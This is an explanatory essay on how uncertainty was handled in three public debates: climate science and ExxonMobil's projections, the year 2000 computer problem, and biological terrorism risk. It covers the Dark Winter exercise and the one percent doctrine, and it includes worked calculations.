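In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes tested sixteen temperature projections from the company's internal documents and scientific papers dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists had modelled some of these themselves and reproduced others from outside research. Oreskes also co-wrote *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), a history connecting the tobacco and climate campaigns.

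The researchers converted each graph into numbers and compared the projected warming with later temperatures, first over time and then relative to the change in the Earth's heat balance. The second comparison was meant to keep a wrong assumption about future emissions from counting against a good climate model. Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% of the projections agreed with what happened. The average projected rate of warming was 0.20°C per decade, give or take 0.04°C.

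They also calculated skill scores. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one that does no better than assuming no warming scores zero. If a forecaster expected 0.8°C of warming and the world warmed by 1°C, the score would be about 80%. The company's projections averaged 72%, while the three that Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

Nobody could have known those scores at the time. In the 1980s Exxon's scientists had the same estimate as university scientists, with similar error margins, and expected the human effect on the climate to become detectable around 2000. The evidence against the company is the contrast between its scientists' views and what its executives said later. In October 1997 Lee Raymond, Exxon's chief executive, told an audience in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. Surface thermometers showed that it was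 warmer, though the satellite record then available, which contained errors, showed little or no warming.

ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong, and that critics had presented well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. It also cited a New York judge who had ruled in its favour in 2019 and had praised its employees' diligence. That case was about whether the company had misled investors over the costs of future climate rules, and the judge said he was not absolving it of responsibility for contributing to climate change.

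Boulder County and the City of Boulder in Colorado are seeking compensation from the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor, partly over alleged deception. The US Supreme Court heard arguments on 5 October 2026. Jones (2026) explains in *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* that the justices are considering whether they can hear the appeal yet and whether federal law bars the claims. No court has tried the allegations themselves, so there is no equivalent of Kessler's findings about the tobacco companies.

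### Giving "likely" a number

The IPCC responded to vague talk of uncertainty by defining its terms. In its reports since 2001, "likely" has meant a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Later reports added "extremely likely", for at least 95%. A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how consistent it is.

Because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives its likelihood terms fixed meanings, readers can follow a conclusion from one report to the next. In 1995 the panel wrote only that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. In 2001 it judged that humans were "likely" the main cause of recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming unequivocal.

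The scale works less well with general readers. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues found that they took "very likely" to mean well below 90%, even with the definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers beside the words brought readers' interpretations closer to the definitions.

### Climate sensitivity from 1979 to 2021

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. If nothing else changed, a doubling would warm the surface by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice exposes darker ground that absorbs more sunlight. Clouds can add to the warming or reduce it. If *f* is the fraction of the final warming that comes from these feedbacks, then:

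warming = 1.2 / (1 − *f*)

An *f* of 0.2 gives 1.5°C and an *f* of 0.6 gives 3°C, but a further rise to only about 0.73 gives 4.5°C. A modest uncertainty about clouds therefore produces a large uncertainty about temperature, especially at the top of the range, which is why high values have been so hard to exclude.

A committee led by the meteorologist Jule Charney gave the first widely used range in 1979, and IPCC authors have revised it since:

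| Report | Range for a doubling of CO₂ | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | none |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

In 2013, it was fair to say that 34 years of research had not narrowed the range in this table. The lower limit had gone back down after studies based on recently observed warming gave lower values than the models did. The panel reported that disagreement and declined to give a best estimate.

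The range then halved, largely because researchers combined separate kinds of evidence. Steven Sherwood and colleagues (2020) used studies of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century, and ancient climates such as the last ice age. Each is imprecise, but their errors tend to have different causes. If three fully independent estimates each had an error of ±1.5°C, their average would have an error of 1.5/√3, or about ±0.9°C. The real estimates are not fully independent, and the gain in precision depends on how researchers combine them, so critics directed their objections at this step.

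Uncertainty of this kind can be analysed, because the range had stated limits that new observations could move. A wide range alone is not enough to show whether emissions should be cut sooner or later.

### Real gaps, and claims that went too far

Some sceptics found real problems. Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed in 2001 that high tropical clouds shrink as the surface warms, letting more heat escape, and that this would keep sensitivity to about 1°C. Later research did not support an effect that large, but Sherwood and colleagues did include a small cooling effect from such clouds.

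John Christy and Roy Spencer, who built the satellite temperature record, argued from 1990 that the lower atmosphere was warming much less than models implied. Other researchers found that the satellites had lost height and that a correction for their drifting observation times had the wrong sign. Fixing these errors removed much, but not all, of the discrepancy. In 2021 the IPCC still judged, with medium confidence, that models overestimated warming in the upper atmosphere over the tropics.

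Some people who wanted faster action also went beyond the evidence. In December 2009 Al Gore, the former US vice-president, said some models gave a 75% chance that the Arctic Ocean would be completely free of ice for part of the summer within five to seven years. The scientist whose work he cited said he would not have put a figure on the likelihood. In 2016 sea ice still covered about four million square kilometres at its summer minimum.

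In 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require emissions to fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of Congress, turned this into a warning that the world would end in twelve years, and later mocked people who had taken her literally. The report described risks that rise with each increment of warming, without a sudden jump in 2030.

Defined terms for likelihood are only as reliable as the evidence behind them. The IPCC made a serious mistake in its 2007 report, which gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035. The date came from a chain of secondary sources, not from research on the glaciers, and the IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010.

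### The American dispute of 2025 and 2026

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded in 2009 that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles. It followed *Massachusetts v. EPA*, a 2007 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the agency's earlier refusal to regulate. The Court said that uncertainty could excuse the agency only if it was so profound that it prevented a reasonable judgment about whether greenhouse gases contribute to global warming. That test is hard to meet because this part of the science was already secure in 1990.

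On 29 July 2025 the Department of Energy published a review of climate science by Christy, Spencer, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin and Ross McKitrick, researchers chosen by Energy Secretary Chris Wright. In a foreword that Curry (2025) reproduced, Wright wrote that many people had an "exaggerated or incomplete" view of climate change. That same week, the EPA proposed rescinding the endangerment finding. According to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), the agency relied on the review to argue that the science was too uncertain to support the finding.

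Much of the review was specific enough to test. *The DOE Challenge to Sherwood's ECS Estimate* (2025) reports that, for climate sensitivity, the five relied on a reanalysis by Nic Lewis, who had criticised the methods, inputs and starting assumptions of Sherwood and colleagues. Lewis's median was 2.2°C, with a likely range of 1.8 to 2.7°C. This is a real scientific disagreement, but it gives little support to rescinding the finding. A sensitivity of 2.2°C still requires feedbacks that add to the warming, with *f* at about 0.45 in the formula above, and it means roughly a quarter less eventual warming than the IPCC's best estimate.

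The group also complained that projections depend on models that overestimate warming. Veronika Eyring, a climate modeller quoted by Carbon Brief, answered that the IPCC had noted in its 2021 report that some models simulate too much or too little warming, and had allowed for this in its projections.

The National Academies, which advise the federal government on science, began their own assessment in response to the EPA's proposal. The resulting report, *Effects of Human-Caused Greenhouse Gas Emissions on U.S. Climate, Health, and Welfare* (2025), concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate, that much of what was uncertain then "is now resolved", and that the evidence of harm is "beyond scientific dispute". This report and the Energy Department's contradict each other less on extreme weather than their conclusions suggest. The Energy Department's group found no long-term US increase in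 hurricanes, tornadoes, floods or droughts, while the Academies' summary emphasises heat, single-day downpours and wildfire severity.

Two environmental groups sued over how Wright had assembled his team. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the team had broken a law requiring advisory committees to open their meetings and records to the public and have a fair balance of members. McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, called the process baffling because Canadian politicians routinely ask groups of experts for reports. The judgment does not affect whether Lewis's figure is right.

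The EPA had dropped the scientific argument by the time it issued its final rule in February 2026. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, report that the agency cited commenters' concerns in a footnote disclaiming any reliance on the Energy Department's review. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues instead that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that does harm through local or regional exposure. It adds that vehicle standards are futile because eliminating all emissions from American vehicles would change temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

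An effect can be real even if it is too small to measure. Climate change has millions of sources, and dismissing each one whose effect can't be measured would excuse nearly all of them. The EPA's 2009 endangerment finding attributed 4.3% of global emissions to American vehicles, and few single industries in any country emit more.

The futility argument also relies on uncertainty. The EPA describes the costs of regulation as "certain and immense" and its benefits as "uncertain and de minimis", meaning negligible. The agency's own estimates do not show such certainty, because whether repeal saves money depends on fuel prices over three decades. As Guillén and Chemnick point out, the EPA estimated that repeal would save $1.3 trillion by 2055 but add almost $1.5 trillion in costs, mostly for fuel and maintenance, before counting any damage to climate or health. If fuel is cheaper than officially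 forecast, repeal would instead save a net $250 billion.

States, cities and campaign groups have challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 5 October 2026, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA*, the court refused young petitioners' request to suspend the rule during the case. It also declined to pause the case to let the EPA consider requests for reconsideration. The court has not ruled on whether the repeal is lawful, and on 19 November Jones described the litigation as still pending. Harvard EELP expects that if the judges accept the EPA's main reading of the Act, future administrations will be unable to use the Act to regulate greenhouse gases. The EPA says its reading holds "irrespective of how ongoing scientific debates are ultimately resolved".

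## The year 2000 computer problem, 1993 to 2000: a feared failure that did not come

In the 1990s many computer experts, consultants and politicians used uncertainty to argue for acting quickly, whereas the cigarette and oil companies had used it to argue for waiting. They knew that many computers would misread dates in the year 2000, a problem that became known as Y2K, but nobody knew how much damage would follow. One of the first warnings to reach a wide audience appeared in a computer trade magazine in 1993. The BBC's *How the UK coped with the millennium bug 15 years ago* quotes its conclusion that "we're accelerating toward disaster".

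### The missing century

Early programmers stored 1968 as 68 because memory was expensive. In *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* (1999), a US Senate special committee put the price of memory in the early 1960s at about $1 per byte, or one character. Leaving out the "19" saved two bytes per date, and hardly anyone expected the programs to be running forty years later.

The trouble starts when a program subtracts one date from another. Suppose a bank lends $1,000 at 5% simple interest from July 1998 to July 2005:

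- With four-digit years, the loan lasts 2005 − 1998 = 7 years and the interest is $350.
- With two-digit years, it lasts 05 − 98 = −93 years and the interest is −$4,650, so the bank seems to owe the borrower money.
- If the program ignores minus signs, it charges the borrower $4,650.

Two-digit years also caused errors when programs compared dates. A shop's card terminal might reject any card whose expiry year was lower than the current year. In 1997 a new card valid until 2000 failed this check, because 00 is lower than 97. Some Y2K failures therefore happened years before 2000.

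Programmers could fix the fault by rewriting every year with four digits. A cheaper repair, called windowing, made the program treat 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. This only postponed the problem until 2020, which the program would treat as 1920.

### What engineers could and couldn't test

Owners could test a computer for the problem by setting its clock forward. The software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) describes several such tests in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*. In a 1997 test at a Chrysler assembly plant, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. When a Swedish nuclear utility ran a test in 1998, the reactor shut down. Thomas led the Y2K consulting business at Deloitte, so he had a stake in the repairs, but these tests are good evidence that some unrepaired systems would have failed.

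Two other dangers seemed much harder to assess. Billions of embedded chips controlled equipment such as pipelines, lifts and medical devices, and engineers could not easily reach most of them. Failures might also spread, so a factory whose own computers worked could still stop if its bank, a supplier or a foreign power station failed. Ross Anderson (1999) found in *The Millennium Bug* that even electricity experts disagreed about where the danger lay. Some expected the central computers to be easy to fix and the chips in remote substations to be impossible to fix, while others expected the opposite.

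Nobody knew whether a particular chip in a particular substation would fail, but engineers could test a sample of chips, and they had some reason to expect good results. The Australian economist John Quiggin pointed out in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that a device can't depend critically on the date if it loses the date whenever its battery is replaced. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, chips in cars and aircraft mostly count running time and don't use the calendar date.

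Sampling was less useful for assessing chains of failure, because a network can break even if most of its parts work. Anderson did have a partial precedent in the IRA bombing of Bishopsgate, in the City of London, in the early 1990s. It destroyed the computer systems of hundreds of firms, and reportedly none went out of business, although companies selling backup computers had long claimed that the average firm could not survive long without its computers. However, those firms could rely on suppliers elsewhere whose computers still worked, whereas the fear about 2000 was that everyone's would fail together.

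### The forecasts

Gartner, a research and consulting company, made the best-known cost estimate. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives that repairs would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide and that 30% of computer applications would not be ready in time, according to Gihyo's *Pacific Connection*. Capers Jones, a software researcher, estimated the cost at more than $1.6 trillion, including over $300 billion for lawsuits and damages.

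Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities in New York, made the most prominent economic forecast. In American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*, he compared the danger to the oil crisis of 1973–74, when US output fell by 3.7%. By July 1998 he put the chance of a severe global recession at 70% and thought the US economy could shrink by 5%.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
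|---|---|---|---|
| April 1996 | Gartner | Repairs will cost $300–600 billion worldwide | Estimates of actual spending run from about $300 billion to $500 billion |
| March 1998 | Ed Yourdon, software author | The US government "will fail on 1/1/2000" | It did not |
| July 1998 | Yardeni | 70% chance of a severe global recession | No such recession |
| July 1998 | Anderson | For Britain: 5% serious national disruption, 15% lesser disruption, 60% disruption through business failures abroad, 20% no measurable damage | Closest to no measurable damage |
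| October 1998 | Gartner | 66% of firms in some critical industries will probably have a failure in an essential system | No reliable count, but no wave of serious failures |

Peter Norvig, a computer scientist who made a much milder forecast, notes that Yourdon softened his prediction in October 1999.

Yardeni's forecast included a probability, a size and a date, so it could be checked against events. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance should expect to be wrong three times in ten, so a single miss does not show that the figure was unreasonable. His reasoning is easier to criticise. American Banker reported his complaints that companies disclosed too little, that key US agencies admitted they could not assess the problem, and that almost no information was available from abroad. These gaps justified a wide range of probabilities but were not a reason to think a recession likely.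 He also argued that repairs were progressing too slowly to meet the deadline, which supports a higher figure, but measuring that progress required the information he said was missing.

In mid-December 1999 Yardeni still expected growth to drop steeply. On 3 January 2000 he said on a conference call that if the next few days went smoothly, "I'll say I was wrong", according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely*.

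### Who gained from alarm

Gartner forecast the cost of the repairs and also sold advice on them. Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996) mocked the $600 billion figure as enough to bankrupt the nation and complained of a "fast-breeding horde of year 2000 consultants". The article calculated its alarming cost per American by dividing a worldwide estimate by the US population. Gartner's range turned out to be about right, but a spending forecast can encourage people to spend, and its accuracy is little evidence of whether the spending was needed.

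Thomas says that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew contained no clock, which forced customers to buy replacements. Customers could be opportunistic too, as when one Cambridge University department asked for a new staffroom microwave.

Quiggin thought consultants had amplified the alarm but not created it. He put more weight on how organisations assign blame. A manager who proposed fixing computers only after they failed would get modest credit for saving money, but could lose a job or a lawsuit if something broke. A manager who repaired everything was safe, because if nothing went wrong, the manager could credit the repairs. In Quiggin's view, this helps explain why English-speaking countries, where people often settle questions of blame through lawsuits, spent so heavily.

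### What people spent and what broke

The Senate committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), put American spending at about $100 billion. Federal agencies accounted for a little over $8 billion of this, far below the $30 billion figure given at a congressional hearing in 1996. International Data Corporation, a market research company, estimated $134 billion for the United States and $320 billion worldwide. These totals are imprecise, partly because organisations used the occasion to buy equipment they would have needed soon anyway.

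The lights stayed on. The committee listed hundreds of failures, most of them small and quickly fixed:

- Eight hundred slot machines in Delaware shut down.
- A one-day delay held up $50 million in Medicare payments.
- A boiler pump failed in the Russian far east, leaving 8,900 people without heat.

The committee had not verified every case or confirmed that the date fault was the cause. Thomas adds the example of a video shop in New York State that billed a customer $91,250 for keeping a film for 100 years at $2.50 a day.

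A few failures were serious. A faulty Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process any data from some intelligence satellites for two and a half hours, and it received very little for several days. In Britain, a computer system used by nine hospitals began to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk learned only later that they should have had further tests. Nobody noticed the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire saw that an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition.

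The number of reported failures is a poor way to compare countries. Japan required even remote institutions to report any glitch that might be related to Y2K, while most other countries may have asked only for serious ones, according to *IYCC Conference Call (5)*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international coordinating centre, although reliable news services had found many there.

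### The prevention problem

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, it is hard to tell whether the precautions worked or the danger was small. This difficulty, known as the prevention problem, came up again in October 2026, when days after emergency fixes for flaws in the web programming language PHP, the feared mass attacks had not appeared.

Let *d* be the damage that would occur without repairs and *r* the share of it that repairs prevent. The damage that actually occurs is then:

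*D* = *d*(1 − *r*)

*D* is 1 if *d* is 100 and repairs prevent 99% of it, but also if *d* is only 1 and repairs prevent nothing. A quiet New Year in a country that repaired nearly everything is equally consistent with both cases. Telling them apart requires evidence from places where *r* was low.

Quiggin compared Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, with countries and firms that prepared much less. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999 and confined its efforts to critical systems, and Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Many small firms in rich countries also prepared little. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year, and the US and Australian governments partly carried out plans to withdraw embassy staff from unprepared countries. All these countries and firms fared about as well as Australia. Quiggin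 concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted, and that organisations should have fixed most systems only when they failed.

Defenders of the repairs had three replies, and each challenges a different part of the comparison.

**Late starters reused other people's fixes.** If so, *r* was high in Italy even though spending was low. Thomas reports that repairing a line of business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996 but eventually fell to a few pennies, because early starters had paid for the development of automated tools. Manufacturers that had corrected their products for American customers could also send the corrections to Italy. Quiggin replied that this is hard to reconcile with the official account, in which engineers had to check vast numbers of devices individually. He also asked why Australia could not have waited as Italy did. Perhaps Australia could have, but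 somebody had to develop the tools, so Italy's quiet New Year cannot show that the early American work was unnecessary.

**They were less computerised.** In that case *d* was lower to begin with. When IDC estimated that hype had wasted $70 billion worldwide, the head of New Zealand's Y2K commission told Chris Barton of the New Zealand Herald that the logic was flawed, because countries such as Russia and Vietnam depended much less on technology. The objection works for Vietnam but is less convincing for Italy. Thomas quotes an attempt by the international coordinating centre to adjust for it by dividing each country's 1999 spending by its number of telephone lines:

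| Country | Y2K spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | about $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | about $38 |

On these figures, Italy spent half as much as the United States for its size, which is far from nothing. But the table covers only 1999, and the United States had started years earlier. IDC's estimate of $134 billion for the whole American effort comes to about $780 per line. If Italy spent little before 1999, the gap in total spending was much wider than two to one.

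Comparing small and large firms within one country avoids much of this difficulty, because the firms share a power grid and a telephone network. The comparison supports Quiggin's view that small firms could safely wait. It is weaker evidence about banks, which ran millions of lines of their own code and could not fix the problem just by resetting a clock or installing a supplier's patch.

**They had failures but repaired them quietly.** If so, the recorded damage is lower than *D*. This certainly happened to some extent. In surveys before 2000, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, and the public had heard of almost none of them. But a government cannot hide a national blackout, so unreported failures do not show that the forecasts of collapse were right. Quiggin also saw the quiet repairs as evidence for his own policy, because they showed that firms could fix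 failures without inconveniencing anyone. His argument holds for failures people notice, but the Down's syndrome tests kept producing plausible results, and waiting for such a system to fail visibly can do a lot of harm.

The comparisons are strong evidence against the claim that unprepared countries would collapse, but they cannot show what share of the spending was wasted. IDC's $70 billion is about a fifth of its worldwide total, while Quiggin thought most of the spending was wasted. Both estimates depend on guesses about what would have happened otherwise.

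Whether the spending was worthwhile also depends on what it was meant to prevent. The 5% fall in output that Yardeni feared would have cost the roughly $9 trillion US economy about $450 billion. To justify $100 billion on that ground alone, repairs had to lower the probability of such a recession by about 22 percentage points (100/450). The Senate committee judged the whole effort justified because the consequences of doing less were "too dire". But organisations could repair some systems and leave others. Checking a nuclear reactor or a hospital laboratory could be well worth the cost even if replacing thousands of office computers was not.

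### What people could have known by 1999

Testing sharply reduced the estimated danger from embedded chips, which had been considered the main uncertainty. In late 1998 and early 1999, 2–3% of chips were projected to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results had lowered the estimate to 0.001%. A British government report counted roughly 7 billion embedded systems in 1996. If each is treated as one chip, the expected number of failures fell from at least 140 million to about 70,000.

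Engineers could find out from a small sample that the first figure was too high. If 2% of chips were faulty, a random sample of 150 would include at least one faulty chip about 95% of the time. Showing that the rate was as low as 0.001% would take about 300,000 chips. By March 1999, the food company Kraft had tested 832 industrial controllers. Only 83 used dates, and about three of those had a problem, or 0.4% of the total. The controllers were not a random sample of the world's chips. Kraft considered all of them critical, so it still had reason to find the three with problems.

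Many published failure rates also counted faults that had little practical effect. A heart monitor that prints the wrong year fails a compliance test, but doctors can still read the trace. In early 1999, Cambridge University collected returns from its departments, institutes and colleges, more than 150 in all. The returns covered medical departments, particle accelerators and college kitchens, among others. Anderson found that none of the faults would have seriously affected the university even if everyone had ignored them until January 2000. Departments reported on themselves, and manufacturers had already supplied patches for the most expensive equipment, so his survey could not rule out trouble at a bank or a power company. It was good evidence about small and medium-sized organisations, which particularly worried the British government.

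Gartner came to expect 35% of failures during 1999, 10% on 1 January 2000 and 55% later that year. Quiggin argued that since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This was a sensible inference, but the estimate was uncertain. If three critical failures had been expected in 1999, the chance of seeing none would have been 5%, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six in 2000. Clocks that failed only at midnight on 31 December could not have given any earlier warning. Even so, five or six failures would have been far less serious than the collapse of a dozen cities.

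Official statements became calmer as these results came in. E-Commerce Times reported that, shortly before 1 January 2000, the international coordinating centre predicted many errors but only "moderate" combined effects, partly because most infrastructure made limited use of digital controls. Some governments quietly dropped their plans to evacuate embassies. But other claims hardly changed. The travel warning about Italy and Germany dates from November 1999, and Yardeni was forecasting a sharp slowdown a month later.

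Anderson published the Cambridge results on 11 December 1999, after most of the money had been spent. He wrote that his warnings in 1997 and 1998 had received "massive coverage", but that journalists had found his reassurance "boring".

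## Biological terrorism, 1995 to the present: danger that could not be ruled out

In the late 1990s, officials who worried about biological terrorism could not test for the danger the way engineers tested for year 2000 failures, by setting a computer's clock forward to see what broke. The danger depended on the plans and skills of people who kept both secret.

### What made the fear reasonable

Between 1989 and 1992, Western governments learned that the Soviet Union had secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of a treaty it had ratified in 1975. In 1995, UN inspectors confirmed that Iraq had hidden a smaller programme since 1974. Both cases proved that a government could conceal such weapons for years.

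The same year, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. The cult had also spent four years trying to produce and spread two disease agents. The arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg (2005) wrote in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* that it failed because it never obtained virulent strains and apparently could not work properly with the strains it had. Aum showed that some terrorists wanted to cause mass deaths with disease, but that a group with money and several years to try could fail.

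In the autumn of 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who had killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had skills and equipment that no known terrorist group possessed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation makes this point in reply to people who treat the letters as proof that terrorists could cause a catastrophe.

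### Dark Winter

In June 2001, a few months before the letters, four American organisations ran an exercise called Dark Winter. Former senior officials played the National Security Council responding to a smallpox attack. Smallpox had been extinct outside laboratories since the late 1970s, and the United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972.

Barrett (2006), in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, lists the exercise's main assumptions. The attackers infected 3,000 people, each patient infected ten others, 30% of patients died, and the country had 12 million doses of vaccine. On the last day of the simulation, organisers told the players to expect ten times as many cases with each further round of infection.

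The assumption that each patient infects ten others matters more than all the rest, because it multiplies at every round:

| People infected by each patient | Infected in the attack | First round of spread | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 |

With a rate of ten, the third round is 37 times as large as with a rate of three. The top row accounts for the figures that made the exercise famous, which Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* gives as up to three million infected and one million dead.

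Leitenberg objected that the historical average was about three. J. Michael Lane, who had run the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), told Scientific American that patients rarely infected more than two or three people. By the time they were contagious, they usually felt too ill to leave their beds. He called the assumption that nobody would effectively isolate them "totally unrealistic". CDC researchers used a rate of three in their own model that year. *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon* (Meltzer, Damon and colleagues, 2001) reports that in that model, an attack that infected 100 people led to about 4,200 cases before quarantine and vaccination ended the outbreak.

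The designers drew on data from 34 European outbreaks that began when travellers brought the virus home, and relied especially on one in Yugoslavia in 1972, in which the first patient infected 11 people. *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006), a later review of 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America after 1945, supports them in part. The first patients infected a median of two people each, with a range of 0 to 38. The median was 12 in outbreaks that spread mainly inside hospitals, five when doctors missed the first case, and one when they recognised it. Doctors in 2001 had never seen smallpox, and many people in the older outbreaks had been vaccinated as children. For a population with no immunity and no controls, *Modeling for a Smallpox-vaccination Policy against Possible Bioterrorism in Japan* cites estimates of about 4.5 to 10 infections per patient.

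So ten new infections per patient was high but possible for the first round of transmission. It is much harder to defend for later rounds. If each Yugoslav patient had infected ten others for three rounds, the outbreak would have passed 1,000 cases. It ended at about 175 because officials isolated patients and vaccinated most of the country. The Dark Winter players could not vaccinate most of their country with 12 million doses, and that shortage was real.

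The anthropologist Andrew Lakoff writes in *Unprepared* that the designers chose the Yugoslav rate because it would produce a cascading crisis, although it was not the most likely rate. No decision the players could make would have prevented disaster. Such an exercise is a reasonable way to train officials or expose a shortage of vaccine, but it becomes misleading when people treat the result as a forecast. The organisers briefed Vice President Dick Cheney and congressional leaders, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cited the scenario repeatedly.

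### The smallpox vaccination campaign

In response, the government agreed in November 2001 to pay $428 million for 155 million doses of vaccine. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate soldiers and, in phases, about 10.5 million health workers and emergency staff before any attack.

Buying vaccine made sense whether each patient would infect three people or ten, because it cost less than $3 a dose and storing it harmed nobody. Vaccinating people in advance was a harder decision. The old vaccine killed one or two of every million people who received it for the first time, or roughly 10 to 20 people if 10.5 million were vaccinated. Because the vaccine also works for up to four days after infection, the only benefit of vaccinating early is to save more lives than vaccinating after an attack would. The break-even probability of an attack is about 1% to 2% if early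 vaccination would save 1,000 extra lives, and 10% to 20% if it would save 100.

Samuel Bozzette, a co-author of the outbreak review, published a fuller calculation with colleagues in January 2003. It favoured vaccinating health workers unless an attack was very unlikely, but vaccinating the public only if a large attack was quite likely.

By the time the campaign petered out in 2003, about 40,000 civilian volunteers had received the vaccine, less than half of one percent of the target. Congress had provided $100 million for state vaccination programmes, or $2,500 for each person vaccinated, although some of the money paid for general planning. It set aside another $42 million to compensate anyone the vaccine injured. Doctors found about twenty cases of heart inflammation among the volunteers, a side effect they had not expected.

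The campaign did leave a core of 40,000 vaccinated staff, the number Lane had wanted, who could have treated the first patients. The stockpile has been more useful, because the government later paid for a safer smallpox vaccine, which health officials used in 2022 against mpox, a related disease.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001, intelligence officials told Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists a few weeks before the September 11 attacks. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, reading from his book on PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney replied that the government had to treat even a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon "as a certainty in terms of our response". He added, "It's not about our analysis." Cheney was talking about a nuclear weapon, but people have since applied his remark to terrorism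 of every kind.

Part of this reasoning is sound. In Time's *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, Cheney describes a "low-probability, high-impact event". A 1% chance of losing 100,000 lives is an expected loss of 1,000, which would justify a large effort to find out what the scientists were doing.

But treating 1% as a certainty goes much further. A government that weighs expected costs should pay up to 1 to prevent a 1% chance of losing 100, but one that treats the loss as certain should pay up to 100. The rule also fails when the response is dangerous. Attacking Pakistan to stop the scientists could have carried a 1% chance of nuclear war. The government would then have had to treat both disasters as certain, and could only have chosen between them by doing the analysis that Cheney had set aside.

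Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observes that the administration did not react to every 1% threat as if it were certain. The doctrine therefore cannot explain why officials acted on some unlikely threats and ignored others.

### Missing evidence and the war in Iraq

On 6 June 2002, a reporter at NATO headquarters asked Rumsfeld why he thought the threat from weapons of mass destruction was worse than the facts showed. Speaking of threats in general, Rumsfeld (2002, *Press Conference*) answered that intelligence agencies had sometimes learned of important events two, six or thirteen years late, and that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". *Taking Decisions Based on Imperfect Information* (2002), his briefing notes for the same meeting, adds that absolute proof cannot be a precondition for action.

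Whether Rumsfeld's maxim holds depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a country has hidden weapons, and a search finds nothing. If the search had a 10% chance of finding any weapons that existed, the probability that the country has them should fall only to 89%. If it had an 80% chance, the probability should fall to 64%. Rumsfeld's examples of late discoveries are good evidence that intelligence agencies were likely to miss hidden weapons, as in the first case, in June 2002, when no UN inspectors had worked in Iraq for over three years.

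Inspectors returned to Iraq in November and carried out hundreds of inspections over the next few months, some at sites that Western intelligence agencies had suggested. They found no stockpiles. This did not prove that Iraq had none, but it was evidence against them and should have made officials less confident.

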